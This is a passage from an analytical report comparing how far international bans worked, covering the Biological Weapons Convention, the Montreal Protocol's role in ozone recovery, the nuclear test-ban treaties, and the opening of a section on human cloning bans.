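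Twenty years earlier, the department named these four countries plus Cuba and Syria, according to Arms Control Today. The list might be shorter now because two programmes ended or because the earlier evidence was poor.

These judgements come from one government, which keeps most of its evidence secret. For Russia, it cites building work at a military virus institute, laws against disclosing the Soviet programme, and decades of declarations with "nothing new" in them. This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove to an outsider that Russia is making weapons today. China denies ever having had an active programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. American intelligence also wrongly claimed in 2003 that Iraq had revived its germ weapons. A 2021 presentation by the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, part of the US military's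 National Defense University, found no public reporting that any country had a large programme.

The drop from eight programmes in 1990 to two in 2025 is weak evidence that the ban worked, because only the 1990 count includes possible programmes. By a looser standard, the 2025 count would be at least three or four. Several programmes also ended for reasons other than the ban: Iraq lost a war, apartheid fell in South Africa, and the Soviet Union collapsed, though the State Department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it.

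### The failure to add inspections

After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, members of the convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to enforce it. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and created an organisation to visit some of these sites and investigate suspected breaches.

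In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft inspection protocol. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the rejection ended the talks. Several other governments also had objections, but because of the American decision they did not have to press them publicly.

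The experience of the 1990s partly supports the American argument. Staff can clean a fermenter before visitors arrive, and a small programme like South Africa's doesn't need a large plant. But when British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they became convinced that the work was offensive, even though their hosts obstructed them. They saw a chamber built for testing explosions, which a vaccine maker doesn't need. Visits can evidently expose a very large programme, and the Soviet one was by far the most dangerous breach of the convention. Visits under the protocol might have exposed another programme that large, or made one harder to build, even if they could not have found every small laboratory.

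Members returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group whose mandate allows for "possible legally binding measures" (quoted in Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024). Progress has been slow. In December 2025 the annual meeting of members opened and closed on the same day after Russia raised a procedural objection (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025). About a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly backed Russia, but its objection was enough because members decide by consensus.

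The United States has proposed using AI to verify the convention and, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has urged other countries to join the initiative. But at the working group's second-last session, in August 2026, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the draft report when the session closed, and that Iran and Russia have been the main objectors in recent sessions. Delegates have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, before a conference of all members in 2027.

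The 93.5% figure is the share of words agreed, and the words still in dispute concern the hardest issues. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Washington non-profit NTI, singles out the deep disagreement over export controls. Some states want easier access to biological technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse it. Even if states agreed on the whole draft in December, it would not create inspectors. It would set up another working group on verification, and delegates were still arguing in August about what that group could discuss.

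### A norm, or a weapon few armies wanted

There are two main explanations for why so few states have biological weapons. One, which Guthrie holds, is that the convention helped to make them shameful. He credits the treaty with "a major part" in keeping the weapons from spreading as widely as commentators had feared. The best evidence for this view is how accused governments behave. Nuclear powers display their missiles, but no government today admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to them. The Soviet Union invented a story about tainted meat and disguised its biological weapons industry as a drug company, which it would hardly have done if the ban had meant nothing.

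The other explanation is that most armed forces never much wanted biological weapons. The United States and Britain gave them up before there was a treaty. States are known to have used them very little since 1945, and the convention cannot explain the first thirty of those years because it had not yet taken effect. On this account, states obeyed the ban when they gave up little by doing so, and the Soviet Union broke it because its military saw a use for the weapons.

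Neither explanation fits everything. If nuclear weapons made biological weapons pointless, the Soviet Union, which had thousands of warheads, should have lost interest as the United States did. Shame did not stop the Soviet Union either. *The Germy Paradox*, an essay series from Eukaryote Writes Blog on why biological weapons are so rare, argues that people's perceptions of a weapon's trade-offs shape a norm more than the actual trade-offs do. The two superpowers had much the same weapon and judged it differently. A treaty can influence such a judgement, because officers are less likely to build plans and careers around something their country has outlawed.

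Low demand for biological weapons probably explains more of the record than the norm against them does. Showing that the norm was the main cause would require examples of governments that wanted these weapons, could have built them, and held back because of the treaty. Such cases may exist in closed archives, but there is little public evidence of them. There is very good evidence that the United States lost interest before the treaty.

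### The convention against the four tests

Countries were slow to join the convention, with China and France staying out until 1984, but membership is now nearly universal. It has 189 members, and Wikipedia's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists only eight states outside it. Of these, Israel, Egypt and Syria matter most because others have long suspected them of interest in biological weapons.

Compliance was much worse among the five permanent members of the Security Council, where it mattered most, than among members as a whole. The Soviet Union ran an offensive programme after joining, and China did too if the American assessment is right. The State Department now finds two members in violation, about 1% of the total, but most of the others did not want biological weapons to begin with.

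The convention probably had a modest effect. It made the American renunciation of biological weapons a legal duty, forced violators to work in secret, and may have deterred some states that were only mildly interested. It did not stop the Soviet Union, the one country determined to build the weapons on an industrial scale.

The aim of the convention, as stated in its preamble, was to "exclude completely the possibility" of anyone using germs or toxins as weapons. It has not achieved this, since the Soviet Union and Iraq both prepared such weapons for war and at least one programme may still be running. There has been no large-scale germ warfare since the convention took effect in 1975, but there was also none in the thirty years before.

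## How much of the ozone layer's recovery is due to the Montreal Protocol?

The gases that the Montreal Protocol controls drift into the open air, where scientists in any country can measure them. Outsiders could not check whether the Soviet Union was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention without getting into its laboratories. The Protocol's results are therefore much better documented than the Convention's, but it is harder to say what would have happened without the Protocol.

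### How the gases destroy ozone

The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere, between about 11 and 50 kilometres up, and absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage crops and cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorine and bromine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related compounds destroy the ozone. These compounds were once common in spray cans, foams, refrigerators and air conditioners.

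NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains how the gases destroy ozone. Air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees the chlorine and bromine. Over Antarctica, a ring of wind called the polar vortex holds cold air in place. The freed atoms interact there with the particles of clouds that form only in extreme cold, and this lets the atoms destroy ozone. This creates the ozone hole, a region of very thin ozone that appears there every year.

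### What the treaty requires

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and tightened its limits through later amendments. Vietnam, for example, joined in 1994. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the country has stopped consuming CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride, all of which the treaty targets. Vietnam is still reducing its use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs).

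The Montreal Protocol is also reducing the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, countries are to cut their HFC consumption by 80% by 2047. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 164 parties have ratified the amendment. Because it is meant to limit warming, its results don't count towards the 1987 treaty's aim of protecting the ozone layer.

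Three other parts of the treaty deal with countries that might be unwilling or unable to take part, and with the need to revise the rules.

- Members limit their trade with countries that have not joined.
- Developing countries have more time to make the cuts, and a Multilateral Fund helps them pay.
- Scientists regularly assess the state of the ozone layer, so governments can see whether the limits are tight enough.

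The fund needs new money every three years. It received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technical panel estimated that it would need $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion for the following three years, the trade site Refindustry reported. VietnamPlus reported that governments agreed on $695 million in November 2026. That would be a cut of more than a quarter, although the panel had estimated that the fund needed an increase of at least $315 million. But the $695 million may be a misprint, since it is $965 million with two digits swapped.

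Every four years, WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a full scientific assessment, which hundreds of experts write and review. NOAA's timetable for the 2026 edition included an outside review of the second draft in April, a 1 June deadline for journals to have accepted every paper cited, and a week-long meeting in Geneva in July to go through the executive summary. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) provides that summary and lists the full report for the end of the year. Governments therefore debate the limits using a shared account of the science. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never had such an account of one another's laboratories.

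### Almost no production, slow recovery

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances according to KT Press, or about 99% according to other reports, but atmospheric levels have fallen much less. Levels in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. A NOAA scientist quoted in IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) says they have since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

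The two figures differ so much because the gases can stay in the air for decades or centuries, and old building insulation and landfills continue to leak them. In 2000, thirteen years after governments adopted the treaty, the chemicals were at their highest level yet, but that level was a poor guide to whether the treaty was working.

"Recovery" here means a return to 1980 ozone levels. The recovery dates in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* come from the 2022 assessment and depend on current policies staying in place.

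| Region | Expected return to 1980 levels |
|---|---|
| Most of the world | By 2040 |
| Arctic | By 2045 |
| Antarctic | Around 2066 |

More recent estimates put Antarctic recovery later. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts it in the 2070s, whereas American government scientists had projected the late 2060s a year earlier. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and emissions from chemical factories could delay recovery by up to a decade.

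Some of the factory emissions are legal because the treaty still lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as *feedstock*, the raw material for other products. According to NRDC, an American environmental group, governments exempted feedstock on the premise that manufacturing uses all of it up. Any that escapes damages the ozone layer.

### A small hole, then a large one

The 2025 ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades. At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring.

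The treaty explains neither result very well, because levels of ozone-depleting chemicals change slowly. In 2026 the polar vortex was unusually large because the weather systems that normally disturb it were weak in August and September. The hole's average area during the peak season rose by 6.3 million square kilometres, from about 18.7 million in 2025 to 25 million in 2026. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger with the chemical levels of 2000. By that estimate, the change in weather between 2025 and 2026 affected the hole's area more than the fall in chlorine since 2000 did.

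Rankings also depend on the starting year. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 but the fourteenth smallest in the full 46-year satellite record, which includes years when the hole was only beginning to form.

Two findings are better evidence of recovery than the size of any one year's hole. The hole has tended to form later in the season, which WMO calls "a robust indication of initial recovery" (quoted in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*). Newman's estimate holds the weather fixed and changes only the levels of ozone-depleting chemicals, so it isolates the effect of their decline. It implies that the 2026 hole would have been roughly 10% to 20% larger if those levels had been as high as in 2000.

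This comparison probably understates the treaty's effect. Its baseline is a world in which the chemicals stayed at their peak levels, but without controls they might have kept rising.

### The world without a treaty

Newman and colleagues (2009) tried to model that "world avoided", meaning what the atmosphere would have become if nobody had regulated the chemicals. Such a model can simulate the chemistry in detail, but the modellers have to assume how much CFC the world would have produced, which chemistry can't determine. If they assume unchecked growth, they credit the treaty with every cut that governments and companies would have made anyway.

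Murdoch and Sandler (1997) argued that countries would have cut CFC emissions substantially even without the Montreal Protocol, because the early cuts matched what they would have done in their own interest. A government that expects its own citizens to get skin cancer has a reason to act whether or not its neighbours do, so the treaty may have formalized decisions its members had already made. Nixon likewise renounced biological weapons before there was a convention banning them.

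Suppose, with invented numbers, that world production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from 100 to 1, and that self-interest alone would have reduced it to 60. The treaty would then account for 59 of the 99 points, or about 60% of the cut.

The Montreal Protocol's share of the recovery could still be much higher than its share of the early cuts. The gases build up in the atmosphere like water in a bath with a slow drain. If the drain removes 30 litres a minute, cutting the inflow from 100 to 60 only slows the rise, and the level doesn't fall until the inflow drops below 30. So even if Murdoch and Sandler are right about the early cuts, those cuts may have produced no recovery at all. The recovery depended on almost every country getting close to zero, and their argument about the first reductions doesn't cover why countries went that far.

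In response to the self-interest argument, Barrett argues that the trade measures changed countries' incentives. A country that stays out of an ordinary environmental treaty benefits from other countries' efforts without contributing. When a treaty limits trade between members and non-members, a country that stays out loses trade, and it loses more as more countries join.

As a second hypothetical example, suppose ten countries trade refrigerators with one another. Joining the treaty costs a country 20 because the substitutes are more expensive. Whether or not it joins, a country loses 5 for every country on the other side of the trade barrier between members and non-members.

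| Others already in | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| 6 | 30 | 20 + 15 = 35 |
| 7 | 35 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| 9 | 45 | 20 + 0 = 20 |

Without the trade rule, joining costs 20 however many others have joined, so no country considering only these costs would join. With the rule, a country does better to stay out until seven others have joined, and to join after that. The rule can't start the process by itself because the first few members lose heavily. The obvious candidates for those first members are countries with their own reasons to cut. Murdoch and Sandler's account may therefore explain why the first members joined, and Barrett's why the rest followed.

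Every country went on to ratify the protocol, as we would expect if Barrett's argument is right. But the money and the extra time also made joining easier for poorer countries, and nobody can observe how many would have joined without the trade limits, so this doesn't prove the argument.

Substitutes also made joining easier, by reducing the 20 in the example. It is hard to say how much of the recovery is due to them rather than to the treaty, because controls create a market for substitutes. A chemical company such as DuPont may change its position on regulating CFCs for one or both of two reasons. It may have a replacement to sell, in which case the technology made the treaty possible, or it may expect regulation and want to be ready, in which case the prospect of a treaty produced the technology.

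### Catching violations from the air

In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, one of the gases that the treaty controls. Researchers traced them largely to eastern China, and the emissions later declined. Even if a factory shuts out inspectors and falsifies its records, the gas still reaches the atmosphere, where scientists can measure it. By contrast, Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, grew for some sixteen years before a defector described it.

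Another gas, HFC-23, shows that a discrepancy between reported and measured emissions is easier to detect than to resolve. HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Around 2014, the emissions implied by countries' reports dropped sharply, but atmospheric measurements showed no such fall. NRDC cites studies suggesting that eastern and northern China account for 20% to 50% of the gap, which leaves at least half of it untraced.

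Delegates were still arguing about such mismatches between monitoring and reporting when they met in November 2025. IISD, a policy institute that covers the negotiations, lists the subject among the meeting's more contentious items. When the delegates met again a year later, the HFC-23 gap was still unexplained. HFC-23 doesn't destroy ozone, so the gap doesn't threaten the ozone layer, but it shows that scientists can measure a discrepancy without being able to account for all of it.

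### The Montreal Protocol against the four tests

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, including all the large producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, whose absence would have mattered most.

Compliance has been very good. The CFC-11 emissions were a real breach, but the near-total phase-out would have been impossible if cheating had been common. We can be more confident of this than of compliance with the biologists' moratorium or the Biological Weapons Convention, because the judgement doesn't depend on a lack of reports from people who had reason to hide violations.

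The Montreal Protocol probably had a large effect. Self-interest and cheaper substitutes may account for much of the early reduction, though models can't determine exactly how much. They explain less convincingly why the phase-out became worldwide and included poor countries where many people had yet to buy refrigerators.

The Montreal Protocol is on course to achieve its aim, but Steinbrecht (2026) expects full recovery to take another few decades, and the ozone hole still opens every year. If every agreement has to be classed as a success or a failure, the protocol should be classed as a success, provided governments keep the controls in place until the chlorine has gone.

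## What did the nuclear test bans stop, and what did they leave running?

Debris from an open-air nuclear explosion drifts across borders, as CFCs do, and scientists in other countries can collect and measure it. A bomb that explodes deep underground may release almost nothing. Three governments banned open-air tests in 1963, but there was no treaty text banning underground tests until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force.

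Countries test nuclear weapons mainly to check that new designs work and to study the effects of the blast. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 tests by eight countries, from the first American one in July 1945 to North Korea's sixth in September 2017. Governments tried several restrictions on testing, with very different results.

### An informal pause, three treaties and some national moratoria

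In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva, though no treaty bound them to the pause. The talks stalled over how to check for underground tests, and in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and conducted 59 tests in four months. The United States resumed within weeks of the Soviet Union.

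The pause probably moved many tests to other years instead of preventing them. *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table that draws on Swedish defence research, gives 116 explosions for 1958, when the three governments hurried to finish tests before the pause, and 178 for 1962, the most in any year. The average for 1957 to 1962, including the quiet years, was about 70 a year, more than double the 33 of 1956. The biologists of 1974 expected their pause to end with a conference and a set of rules, but the governments had no such plan, and their weapons laboratories kept preparing new designs.

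In August 1963 the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In early 1963 the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered two or three.

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, and Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the arguments over Soviet cheating during those years. The treaty limited the size of tests but not their number, and the Soviet Union went from 21 tests in 1974 to 31 in 1978.

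One-sided pauses came next. Gorbachev halted Soviet tests from August 1985 to February 1987, but this did not persuade the United States to stop, and it tested 14 times in 1986. Pauses worked better after the Cold War. The Soviet Union made its last test in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992. Britain had tested at the American site in Nevada since 1962, so the American moratorium stopped British tests too. France paused in 1992 but carried out six final tests in 1995 and 1996. China did not pause until July 1996.

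In September 1996 the UN General Assembly endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3. The treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. But it will take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing.

### Out of the air and into the ground

The counts below come from the same two tallies and exclude the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. "Above ground" includes a few tests in space and under water.

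| Period | Above ground: US, USSR, Britain | Above ground: France, China | Underground: all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–58 | 276 | 0 | 22 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1961–63 | 179 | 1 | 119 |
| 1964–80 | 0 | 69 | 939 |
| 1981–96 | 0 | 0 | 438 |
| 1997–2026 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The three governments that signed the 1963 treaty never tested above ground again, but they carried out 1,199 underground tests between 1964 and 1992. They tested almost as often as before, about 41 times a year compared with about 45 times a year from 1951 to 1963.

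France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France tested above ground until 1974, when it moved its programme underground after Australia and New Zealand had taken France to the International Court of Justice. China continued testing above ground until 1980.

### Less fallout

The countries that signed the 1963 treaty said they wanted to end the radioactive contamination of the environment, and there is very good evidence of progress toward that goal. A nuclear explosion in the air releases neutrons that turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that enters plants and the animals that eat them. By the time of the treaty, tests had roughly doubled the natural amount of carbon-14 in the air of the Northern Hemisphere. The excess then shrank each year as the oceans and plants took up the carbon, and by 1980 it was about a quarter of the natural level.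 Carbon-14 takes thousands of years to decay, so the level could only fall this way because countries had almost stopped adding to it.

Strontium-90, another product of the explosions, resembles calcium, so it collects in bones and teeth. Researchers in St Louis gathered baby teeth from local children and found roughly fifty times as much strontium-90 in those born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. Levels fell in children born later in the 1960s.

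The French and Chinese tests weakened this result only slightly. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* puts their above-ground explosions at 10.0 and 21.9 megatons respectively (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tonnes of TNT). *List of nuclear weapons tests* gives 545 megatons for all countries, so France and China account for about 6%. Fallout doesn't follow total yield exactly, but their share was clearly small.

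The treaty probably made its biggest difference in the Soviet Union, because the United States had already begun to move its tests underground. The United States made 57 tests underground and 39 above ground in 1962, then 43 and 4 in 1963. The Soviet Union had made only two of its 221 pre-treaty tests underground and had shown little sign of moving the rest. Its above-ground explosions totalled 247 megatons, more than any other country's.

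Underground testing still caused some contamination. The United Nations describes the fallout from a fully contained underground explosion as negligible, but some explosions blew radioactive gas and dust out of the ground.

### No slower arms race, and not much less proliferation

The 1963 treaty's preamble also listed disarmament and an end to the arms race as aims, but neither followed. The world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak in 1986, and the superpowers used underground tests to develop warheads small and light enough for one missile to carry several. The treaty may even have helped the testing programmes survive, because it reduced the fallout that had turned the public against them.

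The comprehensive ban had the more modest goal of constraining the improvement of weapons. It has probably made governments reluctant to field radically new, untested designs, but it doesn't stop them from building more of the old ones. China has more than 600 warheads, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*, and added many of them after its last confirmed test in 1996.

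Supporters of test bans also hoped the bans would keep other countries from getting the bomb. Four countries had tested one before the 1963 treaty, and four more have done so since: China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. India had joined the treaty, but it tested underground, which the treaty allows. A country can also build a simple bomb without testing it. The United States did not test the Hiroshima design before using it, and South Africa built six bombs without a confirmed test. A test ban makes it much harder to develop a hydrogen bomb or a warhead small enough for a missile, so it does more to limit what a new nuclear power can build than to keep a country from becoming one. It is close to impossible to separate the effect of a test ban from that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which applies to most of the same countries.

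### How to detect an underground bomb

The negotiators of 1958 to 1963 wanted inspections because they couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and send strong waves along the surface. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so its surface waves are weak compared with its first sharp shock. Most earthquakes also start deeper than anyone can drill. More and better instruments made these differences detectable in smaller and smaller events.

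Judging the size of an explosion was harder. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so American analysts who applied the Nevada scale overestimated the size of Soviet tests. This error contributed to the dispute over whether the Soviets were cheating on the 150-kiloton limit. In 1988 each superpower let the other measure a test at its own site, which helped settle the dispute.

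The comprehensive treaty has its own monitoring network. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that more than 90% of the planned 337 stations and laboratories are ready (Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*). The network records shaking of the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Its designers hoped to detect an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, but Floyd said it can now detect one of 500 tonnes anywhere in the world, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six North Korean tests, according to the CTBTO (2026).

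Floyd concedes that the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, though the treaty bans those too. A government could also set off a bomb in a large cavity, which muffles the shock. Once the treaty is in force, it will let inspectors visit a suspected site in such cases. Until then they can only rehearse, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in November 2026.

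This gap matters less than it might seem. An explosion of a few hundred tonnes is too small to prove that a new hydrogen bomb works at full strength, and a country with no testing experience would find it hard to keep an explosion that small. The countries that have tested most are best placed to benefit from tiny secret tests.

### Old tests and new computers

Governments found it easier to give up testing once they had another way to maintain their weapons. Plutonium and explosives age, and engineers replace worn parts with new ones that are not quite identical, so a government needs some assurance that a warhead made decades ago would still go off. In the 1990s, American laboratories began to get that assurance by simulating explosions on supercomputers and checking the programs against measurements from past tests. They also get new data from powerful lasers and from *subcritical* experiments,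 which squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

The nuclear powers agree that the treaty allows all of this, but Iran disagrees. Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reports the Iranian envoy's complaint that subcritical experiments go against the treaty's spirit.

Simulation works best for countries with many past tests to check it against. The United States has conducted 1,030 tests and China 45, so a complete stop preserves an American lead that a general return to testing would shrink. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports specialists making this argument against new American tests, since other countries would then test too and could catch up. France also cited the need for data to check simulations as a reason for its last test series in 1995, after which it promised to rely on simulation.

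The technology for replacing nuclear tests came from earlier tests, so the superpowers would have given up far more by banning all tests in 1963 than in 1996. This is presumably part of why they accepted a full ban only in 1996.

### Restraint without a treaty in force

Countries carried out about 40 nuclear tests a year up to 1996 and have carried out ten in total since then. India and Pakistan conducted two each in May 1998, counting simultaneous explosions as one test, and North Korea conducted six between 2006 and 2017. None of the three has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and no country that signed it has carried out a confirmed nuclear test since signing.

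The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but it has a better record than most treaties that are. One reason is that it already has some effect. As Floyd points out, a country that signs undertakes not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and 188 countries have signed. The monitoring network is also running before the last ratifications, and Russia still operates the 32 stations and laboratories on its soil.

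But much of the restraint began before the treaty and has other causes. The United States and Russia had both stopped testing by the end of 1992, when the Cold War was over and they had data from hundreds of tests. Each has also had reason to fear that a new test would lead other countries to test.

The evidence that the treaty itself stopped testing is stronger for France and China. Both were still testing in 1996. France finished in January and China in July, and both signed on 24 September, the first day they could. The coming treaty seems to have given them a deadline. They might have stopped soon anyway, having completed the tests they most wanted, but China had announced no earlier moratorium and has since had good military reasons to resume.

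### New threats to test

Five of the nine missing countries have signed but not ratified: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia, the ninth, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States (Kommersant, *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*). It remains a signatory. Russian officials promised at the time not to test as long as the United States didn't (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

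In late October 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the order was unclear. The Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, handles warhead tests, and some people thought Trump meant missiles. Senior officials did not clarify the order in the days that followed.

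The United States went further in February 2026 and accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The American evidence is a seismic event of magnitude 2.75, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, and an American official said that China had muffled the explosion. The monitoring network recorded two very small events that day, twelve seconds apart. Both were far too small for it to identify as nuclear tests, and Deep Cuts, an arms control project, places them more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of China's former test site at Lop Nur. China denies the accusation, and the public data can't settle the dispute, which is the kind the treaty's inspectors were supposed to resolve.

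No government has carried out its threat yet. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty, said the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. On 30 September, the NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off a chemical explosion under the Nevada desert to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026).

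In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a report that the US and China had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, but China rejected such reports. On 19 November, Trump and the Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A few days before the meeting, a Russian envoy had called it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

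### How the bans did on each test

The 1963 treaty bound the three countries that had done nearly all the testing up to then, but not France or China. All five have signed the comprehensive treaty, but only Britain and France are fully committed to it in law. It did not bind India, Pakistan or North Korea, the only countries to have tested since. The informal pause that began in 1958 covered every nuclear power until France tested its first bomb in 1960.

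Compliance with both treaties has been very good. Some underground tests broke the 1963 treaty by venting debris across borders. The Arms Control Association also says there is strong evidence that a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 was an Israeli test with South African help, and both countries had joined that treaty. Nobody can be sure whether explosions below about 500 tonnes have broken the comprehensive ban. The informal pause was easy to abandon because it was not legally binding.

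The 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout but barely changed the number of tests. The 1974 limit stopped only the biggest explosions. The comprehensive treaty probably had a moderate effect. It helped to stop France and China from testing and made it more awkward for the others to resume, but the two largest programmes had ended without it.

The informal pause failed in its aim because it collapsed before the negotiators had a treaty. The 1963 treaty achieved its environmental aim almost completely once France and China followed, but it failed to end testing or the arms race. The comprehensive ban has so far come close to ending nuclear tests, but not to ending the improvement or spread of nuclear weapons. Anyone who counts "the nuclear test ban" as a single case can therefore record a success or a failure, depending on which treaty and aim they have in mind.

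## Did bans prevent human cloning, or was there little demand for it?

The nuclear powers had set off about two thousand explosions before they accepted a complete test ban. By contrast, governments began banning human cloning before anyone could do it, and there is still no scientific evidence of a cloned child, according to Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*. The bans may have prevented cloning, but we would expect the same result if hardly anyone had wanted to do it.

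### Cloning for babies and cloning for cells

To clone a mammal, a scientist removes an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA, and fuses the egg with a body cell from the animal to be copied. A jolt of electricity can then start the egg dividing like an ordinary embryo. In *reproductive cloning*, scientists place the embryo in a womb to grow into a baby. In *research cloning*, also called therapeutic cloning, they keep the embryo in the laboratory and collect its stem cells, which can grow into any tissue. Doctors hoped to grow replacement tissue this way, because a patient's immune system should accept cells that carry the patient's own DNA.

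Research and reproductive cloning are identical until someone transfers the embryo to a womb, so a laboratory that masters research cloning has learned much of what reproductive cloning requires. Few governments defend cloning babies, but many want the stem cells that research cloning can provide. People who believe that life begins at fertilisation object to research cloning too, because it destroys the embryo.

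### From Dolly to a declaration

On 23 February 1997, news broke that Scottish researchers had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell after about 250 failed attempts. Greely (2020) recalls in *Human reproductive cloning* that governments rushed to ban human cloning or to announce that they had already banned it.

International bodies also moved quickly. In 1998 the Council of Europe, an organisation that promotes human rights, adopted a protocol forbidding "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another" (quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*). The protocol legally binds only the countries that ratify it. By 2016 just 23 of the Council's 47 members had done so, according to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017).

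In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. Some governments feared that banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of research cloning, so they wanted to ban both, which governments that wanted research cloning could not accept. In November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the debate, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The treaty failed even though both sides wanted to ban reproductive cloning.

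The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration on 8 March 2005. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) reports that it passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent, so fewer than half of the UN's members voted for it. The declaration calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning, but only so far as they are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that considers research cloning compatible with human dignity can read this as permission. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban* reported that Britain voted against the text and said it would not affect research already under way.

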